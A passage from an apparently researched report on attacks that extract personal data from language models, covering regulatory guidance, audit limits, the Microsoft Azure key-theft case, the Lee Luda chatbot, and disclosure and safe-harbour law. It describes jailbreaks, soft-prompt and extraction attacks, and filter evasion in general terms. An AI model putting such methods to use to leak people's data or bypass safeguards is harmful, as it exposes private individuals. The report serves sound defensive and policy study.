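The EDPB was also revising its own advice in 2026. Under its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), open for comment until 30 October, whether data are anonymous depends on who holds them. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) explains that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another with better means of identifying people. Applied to models, this could mean that a developer with the weights holds personal data, while a shop using a filtered chatbot does not.

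Another draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), focuses on measures taken before training. It suggests excluding websites that are full of personal data, filtering out text in recognisable formats such as phone numbers, and replacing real data with synthetic data. These measures are probably more reliable than unlearning, though filters miss some personal details.

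Regulators have begun to challenge claims that data are anonymous. Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, reports that Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over patient data it had wrongly described as anonymous. The case did not involve a language model. In Britain, the Information Commission published its expectations of generative AI developers on 8 October 2026, including how they handle people's rights over their data. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, finds that these expectations broadly match the EU's approach but differ on documentation and sensitive data.

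### What a failed attack proves

An auditor can put a number on a failed test, but only a limited one. If an attack recovers nothing about n randomly chosen people, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would work on no more than about

3 / n

of everyone in the training data. Testing 3,000 people without a single leak gives an upper limit of 0.1%. If the training data cover ten million people, that still leaves room for 10,000 leaks. To get the limit down to ten people, the auditor would have to test three million.

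An audit result applies only to the attack and the model version the auditor tested, and a better attack could give a different result. Random sampling can also miss the people most at risk, such as someone whose address appears on dozens of nearly identical pages, so an auditor should test them separately.

A complaint from one person is easier to investigate because the auditor knows what to look for. They can try many prompts on every version of the model the company still offers. They can also compare the probability the model assigns to the person's real phone number with those it assigns to thousands of made-up ones, as in the canary tests. If the real number is no more likely than the others, that is much better evidence of removal than a refusal. But the auditor needs the phone number to run the test, so someone has to keep a copy of the data the person wanted erased.

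### Whether strong tests help intruders

A test good enough to convince a regulator would also be useful to someone who wants to steal the data. The soft prompt from Schwinn et al. worked on questions it had not been tuned on, so an auditor who tunes one on harmless test questions has also made a tool that can be used on other questions. Schwinn et al. and More et al. both published their code.

When customers can use a model only through a chatbot, an auditor such as a regulator has an advantage over them, because the developer can give it access to the weights. A soft prompt is useless to a customer who can only type words, so publishing soft-prompt attacks adds little risk to closed models. But anyone can question a model repeatedly. More and colleagues noted that in 2024 a $5 subscription allowed 3,500 queries a minute to GPT-3.5, or about five million a day.

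The auditor also has the correct answers. More and colleagues point out that they used the training text to identify real leaks in their tests, while an attacker would have to pay for the extra attempts and then work out which results were real.

The results of an audit are more dangerous than its method, because a full log of successful extractions lists confirmed personal details with a prompt that produces each one. The EDPB's approach doesn't require the developer to publish this log, only to show its evidence to the authority. A developer could publish the method, the number of people whose data were tested for and the number of leaks, and give the prompts and replies only to the authority. Outsiders could then judge how thorough the test was without seeing anyone's personal details.

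This arrangement works less well for open-weight models. An intruder can run the auditor's strongest attack on a downloaded copy, without query limits or anyone noticing. The developer therefore has to run that attack before release, but an intruder can still use any stronger attack that appears later.

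## What attackers have been caught doing

People caught misusing commercial AI services have mostly used stolen accounts and prompts already circulating online. None of the cases below shows anyone using a researcher's attack tool to hurt people, though few of them include the attackers' exact prompts.

### Microsoft's case against a group selling stolen access

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. An API key is a long password that a customer's software sends with each request. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used them to sell access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models. Microsoft didn't know how the group had obtained all the keys. Customers sometimes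 leave keys in code they publish, and Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources. According to slides published by NCSL, an association of US state legislatures, 379 keys were compromised. Microsoft replaced them and told the customers.

According to the complaint, the group built two programs. One, de3u, let users request images from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, without writing code. The other was a relay server that passed the requests to Microsoft and saved the returned images. The software also helped users get forbidden requests past Microsoft's content filters. Microsoft says the group made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

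Microsoft filed the case in Virginia on 19 December 2024 against ten people it couldn't yet identify. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reports that a judge let the company seize a website central to the scheme, which became public on 10 January 2025. The seizure gave Microsoft more evidence, and on 27 February it named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that the defendant in Iran controlled de3u's website and code, that the one in Hong Kong kept a version of the relay that worked with Google's cloud service, and that the other two ran relays for the services of Microsoft and several other companies.

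Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. Seven other defendants, still unnamed, were users. Four allegedly made abusive images, and the other three got in but apparently made nothing that broke the rules.

Some members of the group responded to the lawsuit by blaming one another. Others posted the names, personal information and sometimes photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, a privacy leak that did not come from a language model. One email to the lawyers described a relay with more than 3,500 users. That figure may be unreliable, because Microsoft suspected that several of the people writing to it were members trying to shift the blame.

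Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. According to its running list of operations, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, the seizures cut off the group's income. The list reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for other groups but mentions no arrest or conviction in this case. The complaint gives only Microsoft's side.

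The group used software that was on public code-sharing sites, so this misuse relied on published tools, but the group and its associates had written them. Microsoft doesn't mention any automated search for adversarial prompts in its description of the tools. It left the prompts out of its court filings to stop them spreading, so outsiders can't check whether any came from published research. The case also concerns images, so it is only indirect evidence about written abuse.

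Still, the case shows why this kind of attacker wanted stolen keys. The victim is charged for the images, and the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. ARCA and the 2023 attack code offer neither advantage. They help attackers get past filters and safety training, which the group seems to have done by trial and error.

### Lee Luda, a chatbot that needed no attack

Privacy leaks and toxic content can both occur without an attacker. Lee Luda, also called Iruda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, gained more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger within a month of its release. In early January 2021, users complained that it made racist and homophobic remarks and insulted disabled people. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, opened an investigation on 12 January.

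Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises the findings. The developer, Scatter Lab, had collected people's conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular messaging service, through two earlier apps. It trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion of these messages, from 600,000 users, without trying to delete or encrypt names, mobile numbers or addresses. The apps' terms mentioned "New Service Development", but the regulator held that nobody could have understood this to mean that their private messages would be used to train a chatbot.

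The chatbot chose each reply from Scatter Lab's database of 100 million messages from women in their twenties. Every reply was therefore a message a real woman had written in a private chat, and the chatbot could reveal a personal detail by choosing the wrong one. Its insults presumably came from the same database, so both harms may have had the same cause.

Scatter Lab had also posted models on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, from October 2019 to January 2021. The files included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages that revealed 22 first names, 34 locations, and people's gender and relationships. Anyone who downloaded the files could read these messages without prompting a model.

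On 28 April 2021, the regulator found eight violations of the privacy law and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, about $92,900. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) lists this as a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million. The total was about 15 US cents for each of the 600,000 users. All eight violations concerned personal data, so the penalty did not address the hateful remarks.

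Cho's *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* reports that Scatter Lab, in its apology that January, had said it would delete personal information only for users who asked. The other people in those chats might never have known to ask. Users also brought a class action over the use of their data without consent. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a judgment of 12 June 2025 that is under appeal.

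Most defences against memorisation would have been useless here, because Scatter Lab's software copied its replies from a database. An automated test like DeepMind's would probably have exposed both problems. This is an argument for testing tools, though Scatter Lab could have found the privacy problem by looking at how its own product worked.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Before 2023, many security practitioners doubted that criminals used the methods in research papers. At a seminar in Germany in July 2022, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) checked this by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

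The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose software uses machine learning to recognise phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the software could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. The researchers examined these pages by hand and found that most looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the criminals had used tricks known for decades.

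This sample contains only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. The detector might have confidently classified a well-made adversarial page as harmless, in which case nobody would have sent it for review. Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the working method that takes the least money and labour, and that researchers measure both badly. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, and the winners apparently saved queries by spending more time. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from leading security conferences. Of the 88 that dealt with attacks on machine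 learning, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

Published code mainly saves attackers labour. A criminal who would never spend weeks building a gradient-guided search might run one that takes ten minutes to install. The study appeared in February 2023, five months before attack code against safety-trained chatbots was released, so it can't show whether that release changed anyone's behaviour.

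Later work on conventional classifiers mostly agrees with the study but adds little new evidence about criminals. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and didn't investigate the question separately. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on commercial image-recognition services. The attacks worked less well there than in research papers, which had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries.

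*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks that other publications had described as real. Some were tests that academics ran without malicious intent, occasionally on live commercial systems, so a long list of "real-world" attacks can contain few crimes.

The reasons intruders don't use gradients against network defences apply poorly to language models. According to the 2026 study, an intruder can't access the gradients of the detector protecting a company, and the detector isn't built to answer strangers' queries. But anyone can compute gradients on an open-weight language model, and chatbots are built to answer strangers. The argument that gradient attacks take too much effort is still strong, because people can write effective jailbreaks by hand.

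An attacker can also search automatically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best, a cruder version of a gradient-guided search. EvoTox and ToxSearch work in a broadly similar way on text. So even if criminals turn out not to compute gradients, they could still be using attack tools.

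### Copied prompts and borrowed tools

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes jailbreak attempts on its Gemini chatbot as "Basic and based on publicly available prompts". TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that Google found hacking groups from more than 20 countries misusing Gemini, but that the groups failed to find any new technique for attacking it.

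This is the best evidence that attackers use published material, in this case finished prompts. But "publicly available" is a broad description, and the prompts may have been handwritten jailbreaks from internet forums, not based on published research.

Google's later reports describe attackers who are much better at using AI. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware that uses AI to change its own behaviour while it runs. By May 2026, the group was describing "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Google also announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a software flaw that nobody had yet fixed. Google may have stopped that attack before it began.

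In these cases the attackers wanted AI to help them break into other systems, so they had little reason to make a model insult someone or recite its training data. Google (2026) reported in February that it had seen no direct attacks on leading AI models by the most capable hacking groups, which are usually state-backed. The amount of misuse in 2026 is very different from January 2025, but it isn't clear that attackers' need for an automated search for adversarial prompts has changed.

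Criminals sometimes adopt defenders' tools. Derczynski and colleagues based their case for releasing garak partly on experience in conventional cybersecurity. That experience includes Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that lets security professionals imitate an intruder. Microsoft calls illegal copies of it a preferred way for ransomware gangs and state-backed hackers to install malicious software. In 2023, Microsoft, the program's owner Fortra, and an association of health organisations went to court to disrupt the servers behind these copies.

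Criminals got hold of Cobalt Strike even though it was sold only to approved customers, and it helps them make money. There is no equally obvious way to profit from toxic text, and memorised phone numbers are worth little when the attacker can't choose whose they are. If someone worked out how to extract valuable data about chosen people, the low level of interest seen so far would be a poor guide to future misuse.

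### Model extraction, data breaches and memorised text

The word "extraction" can cause confusion in threat reports because it can mean copying a model as well as recovering its training data. Google reported in February 2026 that it had seen and blocked frequent *model extraction* attacks by private companies and others outside government around the world. In these attacks, someone sends a model many queries and uses the replies to build a cheaper imitation. Google describes this as corporate espionage. It harms the developer, whose investment is being copied, and doesn't have to reveal anything about people in the training data.

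Ordinary data breaches are a separate kind of case. Asia Economy's *User Personal Information Leak* reports that South Korea's privacy regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than 4% of Scatter Lab's penalty, over a leak of personal information about people who had signed up for ChatGPT.

| What happened | What leaks | Where it was stored | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of memorised text | Passages of training text, sometimes with personal data | The model's weights | Nasr and colleagues' attack on ChatGPT |
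| Model extraction | The model's abilities | The model's weights, imitated through its replies | Attempts that Google reported in 2026 |
| Data breach | Users' accounts or conversations | The company's ordinary computer systems | The ChatGPT leak behind the Korean fine |
| Copied replies | Private messages | A database that the chatbot quotes from | Lee Luda |

Data breaches and extraction attacks need different remedies. After a breach, a company can close the hole and tell the affected users, because it knows who they are, but after an extraction it may have no way to contact the people named in the text. If news that "an AI company leaked personal data" refers to a breach, it is not evidence that extraction attacks are common, and stronger protection against extraction would not have prevented the leak.

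Researchers carried out all the extractions of personal data described in earlier sections, including those from GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The team that obtained email addresses of *New York Times* employees came closest to what a criminal would want because it targeted a chosen group, but it told the newspaper what it had found.

A thief who wants API keys might not bother to extract them from a language model. A model trained on public code could memorise a key that a programmer had left there by mistake, and GPT-2 did memorise random strings of characters. But the model's training data would be months or years old, and the key's owner might have replaced it since. Searching the public code directly is a better way to find a working key, and some thieves have built software to do that, according to Microsoft's complaint.

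### Thefts that would leave no trace

Theft of memorised data would be hard to confirm even with the company's full cooperation. An investigator would need the training text to show that it contained the details, and a record of the conversation to show that the model had output them. Even then, the attacker might have found the same details elsewhere, such as a phone number in an old directory.

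According to Microsoft's complaint, the Azure OpenAI Service stores prompts and replies for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but stores none for customers who have permission to switch this monitoring off. The complaint also describes filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and optional ones for jailbreaks and copies of known text or code. A list of strangers' phone numbers wouldn't obviously set off any of these. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with the developer.

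Suppose that each theft independently has a chance q of becoming public. After n thefts,

P(no theft is publicly known) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If each theft of personal data from a language model has a 1% chance of becoming publicly known, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 thefts will be. The real chance of a theft becoming known is uncertain but probably low, since someone who gets an unwanted call has no reason to suspect that their number came from a language model. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

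Abusive text is easier to notice because the victim usually reads it. But a threatening message doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it, let alone whether the sender used an attack tool. Google DeepMind (2024) analysed nearly 200 media reports of generative AI misuse from January 2023 to March 2024 and listed bullying and harassment among its concerns. Such a collection can include only cases that someone recognised as involving AI and a journalist chose to cover.

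Companies also decide what to publish about attacks on their own products, and they have more interest in showing that they catch attackers than in describing the ones who succeeded. Google's statement that it had seen no direct attacks covers only the most capable hacking groups. A stalker looking for an ex-partner's address is more likely than these groups to use an extraction attack, but less likely to appear in a company's threat report.

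## How researchers disclose attacks, and the law they work under

Researchers, rather than criminals, carried out the known extractions of personal data from language models, so how they disclose flaws largely determines who learns of them first. Software security has an established routine called coordinated disclosure, but much of the research on attacking language models comes from natural language processing (NLP), where that routine is new. Researchers who test commercial chatbots without permission risk losing their accounts and may be breaking anti-hacking laws.

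### What 80 papers left out

Lent and colleagues studied how far NLP researchers follow the ethical norms of cybersecurity. They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for "security" combined with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". They judged relevance from the titles, checking abstracts when unsure, and kept 60 papers from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They estimate that this is about a third of the security papers at the field's main conferences. They left out preprints, including the 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues. The sample also excludes security conferences such as USENIX, where Carlini and colleagues presented the GPT-2 attack. Researchers who publish there are probably more used to warning companies.

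For each paper, they looked for an ethics section, then read the conclusion, limitations and introduction, and finally searched the whole text for "ethic". They looked for mentions of misuse and disclosure in a similar way, with search words such as "malicious", "contact" and "company". They also followed links to code and did not count an empty repository as published code.

Forty-one of the 80 papers did not discuss ethics. None reported coordinated disclosure, and 36% had no usable public code. Misuse came up most often in papers on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. It came up least often in papers on adversarial attacks, the group closest to tools like ARCA.

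The survey's finding that no paper discussed dual use depends on how the term is defined. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the malicious reuse of work that its creators developed without harmful intent. Lent and colleagues count such reuse as misuse, which some of the surveyed papers did mention.

It is more striking that the search found no coordinated disclosure at all, though many researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, or old free ones such as BERT, where a warning would achieve little. Others tested newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, and did not say whether they had told the company. Some may have given notice without mentioning it, and the search could have missed a sentence such as "we notified the developer" in an appendix, because "notify" was not among the search words.

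The researchers in the sample disagreed about whether their work carried any risk. Some who proposed defences said these were unlikely or even impossible to misuse, while others warned that attackers could study a defence to get round it. The warning looks right, since Nasr and colleagues later broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

### Why disclosure fits models poorly

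With ordinary software, the finder reports a flaw, the company writes a patch, and users install it. The wait before disclosure matters because attackers move fast. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers were using more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure.

This still works for the software around a model. But removing a memorised phone number or a tendency to produce slurs may mean retraining the model at great expense, because neither comes from a faulty line of code. Lent and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a public image dataset that turned out to contain child sexual abuse material. Its creators took it offline, but developers who had already trained models on it had to choose between retraining and accepting the risk. The warning was still useful because it allowed them to make that choice.

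One flaw may also affect many companies' models, since an adversarial prompt that works on one model can work on others. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a researcher has to contact each company separately. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Google's bug programme for AI sends reports of harmful content to a separate channel, so a tester who finds both harmful content and a security flaw may have to file twice.

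FLARE-AI is an attempt by Longpre and colleagues to create a single form for reporting flaws. It has six required fields, produces a report in a standard format and can send it to several developers and public registries at once. The form asks at the start whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, because even keeping the evidence can then be illegal, and it directs those reports to the authorities. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions with security researchers, but have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. It reduces the paperwork, but a developer who receives a report may still have no fix for the flaw.

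Disclosure is harder still for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall the copies and may have stopped maintaining the model. Lent and colleagues discuss a similar dilemma from cybersecurity, in which researchers find a flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Telling patients respects their right to know but may frighten them without helping them. The case for telling users of a flawed language model is stronger, since they can usually switch to another one.

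### Sixty to ninety days' notice

Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers contact the affected companies 60 to 90 days before publication and say in the paper that they did so. For an open-weight model, they suggest at least trying to reach its developer or the platform that hosts it.

For a commercial chatbot, the disclosure period is long enough to block a prompt or add a filter, as in the ChatGPT extraction case, but often too short to train a new model. Waiting for a new model could take much longer, and someone else might find the flaw in the meantime. A fixed period is therefore a reasonable compromise for commercial services. For models whose weights are already public, the notice would do more good if it also reached the people who use them.

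They also want researchers to consider harm before an experiment starts, including the harm of not running it. One study they praise attacked a model that contained planted canaries, so it exposed nobody's real data. They ask for tests in more languages, too. English appeared in 97% of the papers, and only one dealt with a truly low-resource language, Tibetan. Other researchers, however, have bypassed safety training with prompts in languages that have little training text.

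They advise researchers to release working demonstration code "when appropriate" and otherwise to explain why they haven't. If the code is too dangerous to release, they say, researchers should ask whether to publish the finding at all. They argue that criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack from a paper, while defenders are too busy to do so. Two of them, Derczynski and Galinkin, also built garak, so they are not neutral about open tools.

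As with the 2023 attack code, their argument leaves out unskilled attackers, who benefit most from ready-made code because they can't rebuild an attack themselves. The words "when appropriate" leave this judgement to the researcher, and the survey suggests that many researchers haven't thought about it.

### A misuse checklist

Kaffee and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers and practitioners between April and June 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their work, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the field as a whole may have done less to prevent misuse than these figures suggest.

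They used the answers to draw up eight questions for researchers to ask themselves. The table applies these questions to a typical attack tool, with illustrative answers.

| Question | Likely answer for an attack tool |
|---|---|
| Did you state the intended use? | Yes |
| Could companies or governments use it for surveillance? | Yes, if it extracts personal data |
| Could it have a military use? | Yes |
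| Could someone use it to harm or oppress people, especially marginalised groups? | Yes |
| Could someone use it to manipulate people, for example with disinformation? | Yes |
| Did you use your institution's or other resources to limit misuse? | Varies |
| Did your institution give you ethics training that covered misuse? | Varies |
| Did an ethics board review the work for dual use and approve it? | Varies |

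Lent and colleagues object that in security research the answer to the checklist's questions about military use, oppression and manipulation will typically be "yes". The checklist therefore can't distinguish tools that are safe to publish from those that aren't. It has no question about warning the developer, whether a fix exists, or how much skill the attack takes. Kaffee and colleagues also left out crime, as too broad, and cyberbullying, because it overlapped with oppression. Both are among the most likely misuses of a tool that finds phone numbers or produces abuse.

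In fairness, they wrote the checklist for all of NLP and call it a starting point. A short list could prompt someone building a translation system to consider surveillance for the first time. But people who build attack tools already know that the tools can do harm, and they need help deciding what to release, to whom and when. The recommendations from Lent and colleagues are more useful for that, though they leave the hardest judgement open.

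### Borrowing rules from biology

Biologists have argued about dangerous publications for longer than AI researchers have. In the early 2010s, researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The dispute led to publication restrictions that lasted a few months and a freeze on US federal funding for such research that lasted until 2017. The US government calls this kind of work *dual-use research of concern*, and an official advisory board listed seven categories of it, including research that makes a vaccine less effective.

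Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, rewrote the seven categories for AI. They compare weakening a vaccine to language models outpacing the tools that detect machine-written text. A search that defeats safety training might be a closer match to the vaccine example. They conclude that research on powerful generative AI as a whole belongs under such rules. That is far too broad to help with attack tools, because it would put a study of how to reduce insults in the same class as a study of how to produce them.

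The categories might work better if reviewers applied them to individual projects, but the definition that Grinbaum and Adomaitis adopt covers threats to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. An attack that extracts instructions for making a pathogen could qualify, while one that makes a chatbot insult a celebrity or leak a handful of phone numbers would not.

In biology, guidance on dual-use research asked scientists to imagine scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", which few knew how to do. The rules are enforced mainly through government grants, which most large AI developers don't depend on. A similar system for AI could restrict a university team that publishes an attack without restricting the company that sells the vulnerable chatbot.

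More practically, they suggest that independent people should red-team models and that the results should appear alongside the model. This would increase demand for attack tools and make them part of the safeguard.

### What conferences ask of authors

Conferences have more influence over academics than voluntary checklists do because they can refuse papers. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main NLP conferences, has adopted a code of ethics that asks computing professionals to consider whether people will use their work in socially responsible ways. Kaffee and colleagues reported in 2023 that the association's conferences had recently made ethics statements mandatory. Its reviewing system also had a "Responsible NLP Research" checklist, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had its own.

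According to Kaffee and colleagues, no existing checklist covered dual use. As of 2023, researchers who released an attack tool therefore had to meet general ethical requirements, but these checklists included no specific question about malicious reuse. The 41 papers that did not discuss ethics had all passed peer review, though some may predate the mandatory statements.

University ethics boards leave a similar gap, because they mainly protect people who take part in a study. A stranger whose address a model reveals during an experiment is not a participant, and an attack on a model may have no participants. Some researchers have suggested separate boards that would review proposed projects for their effects on society.

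### Terms of service

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies' usage policies generally prohibit prompts meant to produce harmful output, but red teams have to send such prompts. The company can respond by suing or by closing the researcher's account, which may also stop their other work. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

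The effects are harder to measure. Longpre et al. report, from their own experience and talks with colleagues, that researchers delayed studies, chose milder attacks or shared results only with a few contacts. They don't count how often this happened, and people who were never in trouble had less reason to speak up. Still, researchers have a clear incentive to avoid the most useful tests, those on products with millions of users.

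Some researchers ask companies for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. The legal part would protect researchers from lawsuits if they follow the company's disclosure policy. The technical part would protect their accounts from suspension. A company could stop abusers from posing as researchers by letting universities or charities approve accounts in advance, or by offering a proper appeal after a suspension.

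Researchers can avoid most of these problems by attacking an open-weight model on their own computer. Lent and colleagues note that cybersecurity researchers don't usually seek consent for local tests, even where a licence forbids them. However, results from these tests may not hold for the commercial chatbots that most people use.

### The position in the United States

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under it. The policy covers testing for security flaws that is designed to avoid harm and whose results are used mainly to improve security or safety. It is only guidance for prosecutors, as Lent and colleagues point out, so the research may still be unlawful and a later administration could change the policy. The policy also doesn't stop a company from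 closing an account or suing over its terms of service.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot that produces slurs has a "security flaw". In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. A tester who extracts private data probably has a stronger claim to protection than one who measures toxicity, though both may use the same tool.

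Companies have begun to fill this gap themselves. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people to find flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also promises to support the researcher if someone else sues over the authorised work. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne intends the safe harbour to cover AI safety as well as conventional security.

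The promise applies only to systems that the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests whether one prompt works on four companies' chatbots needs the promise from all four. In June 2026 the FLARE-AI study still called protection for good-faith researchers "essential".

### The position in the United Kingdom

The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Security firms have long complained that it also applies to legitimate testing. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence, a protection written into the law that a researcher could rely on in court.

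In May 2026, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described a very narrow proposed legal defence, citing people who had seen the plans. The defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems by British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, about 300 people or 0.4% of the industry's workforce. They would have to do the testing in person and stop as soon as they found a flaw.

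Rules like these would work poorly for language models. A reply containing a phone number is weak evidence of a leak, because the model may have invented the number. Tools such as garak also send their prompts automatically, and The Record found that the plans did not address testing by AI agents. The government reportedly feared that a broad defence would protect criminals from prosecution. Industry representatives replied that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and report no trouble prosecuting hackers.

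On 9 December 2026 the government launched a plan that again includes a statutory defence. Its purpose, according to the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026), is to let "cyber security companies" test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution. That sounds wider than scanning, but it doesn't mention academics or independent researchers. Most of the plan depends on a bill that the government had not yet published, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026). For now, British researchers have no such defence. It is uncertain whether the Act applies to someone who types hostile prompts into a chatbot through an ordinary account, and this may depend on what the company's terms authorise.

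### The European Union, and duties to test

In the EU, researchers' risk of facing hacking charges depends largely on national law, so it varies between member states. Researchers who extract real people's details from a model must also consider the GDPR, because they then hold personal data. Even if they mask names in the published paper, they still have to decide how to store the raw output.

The EU demands more of developers than Britain or the United States does. Article 55 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those classed as posing "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing to find large-scale dangers. A developer could probably comply without measuring how often its model outputs insults or private phone numbers. The EDPB's opinion on anonymous models gives developers a more direct reason to test for leaks,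 but only if they claim that their models contain no personal data.

Article 73 of the same Act covers the reporting of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. An incident means harm has already happened, so the article would normally not cover a weakness that a researcher finds before anyone is harmed.

Britain has no general equivalent of Article 55. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports an amendment of 19 October 2026 that would help the government learn how AI security incidents occur, which is different from a duty to look for flaws beforehand. American federal law also appears to have no such general duty. In both countries, the developer mostly decides whether to test a chatbot for abuse or memorised personal data before release, and outsiders who want to check afterwards need the developer's permission.

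## Where the cases agree and differ, and how benefit weighs against misuse

Researchers who find a way to attack a language model can keep quiet, tell the developer privately or publish. The best choice depends largely on whether anyone can fix the flaw and on what attackers could do without the researchers' help. The cases differ a good deal on both points.

| Case | Access needed | Harm exposed | Who could fix it | How others learned of it | Known misuse |
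|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 extraction, 2020 | Replies and token probabilities | Memorised text, some with contact details | OpenAI, but only in later models | Researchers told OpenAI, then published the method and code | None |
| DeepMind's chatbot test, 2022 | Replies only | Insults, copied text, contact details | DeepMind | DeepMind published its own results | None |
| ARCA, 2023 | Weights and gradients | Toxic completions | Developers, but only in later models | Researchers published code and prompts | None |
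| Attack on safety-trained chatbots, 2023 | Weights of open models, then replies from commercial ones | Threats and other forbidden content | Companies could block known prompts but had no general fix | A few days' notice, then a paper, code and some prompts | None confirmed |
| ChatGPT extraction, 2023 | Replies only | Memorised text, some with contact details | OpenAI could block the prompts, but the text stayed in the weights | 90 days' notice, then a paper | None |
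| Attacks on unlearned models, 2024 | Weights for soft prompts, replies only for repeated questions | Facts the model was meant to have lost | The developer, before release | Researchers published a paper and code | None |
| Azure key thefts, 2024 | Stolen API keys | Sexual images of real people | Microsoft | Microsoft sued | Thousands of harmful images, according to Microsoft |
| Book extraction, 2025–26 | Replies only | Long copies of novels | Four companies, in part | 90 days' notice, then a paper without the long copyrighted outputs | None |

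The only case with known misuse involved stolen keys, not a researcher's attack tool. The others may still have led to harm, since a theft of memorised data would leave few traces. No developer in the seven research cases has publicly shown that it removed the underlying flaw. A company that runs a chatbot can at least add a filter the same day, but OpenAI can't change the copies of GPT-2 that people have downloaded.

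### Three advantages for attackers

Perez and colleagues ended their study of DeepMind's chatbot by listing the advantages that attackers and developers each have. Attackers need only one success, may find harms the developer never thought to test for, and often have prompts that also work on other models.

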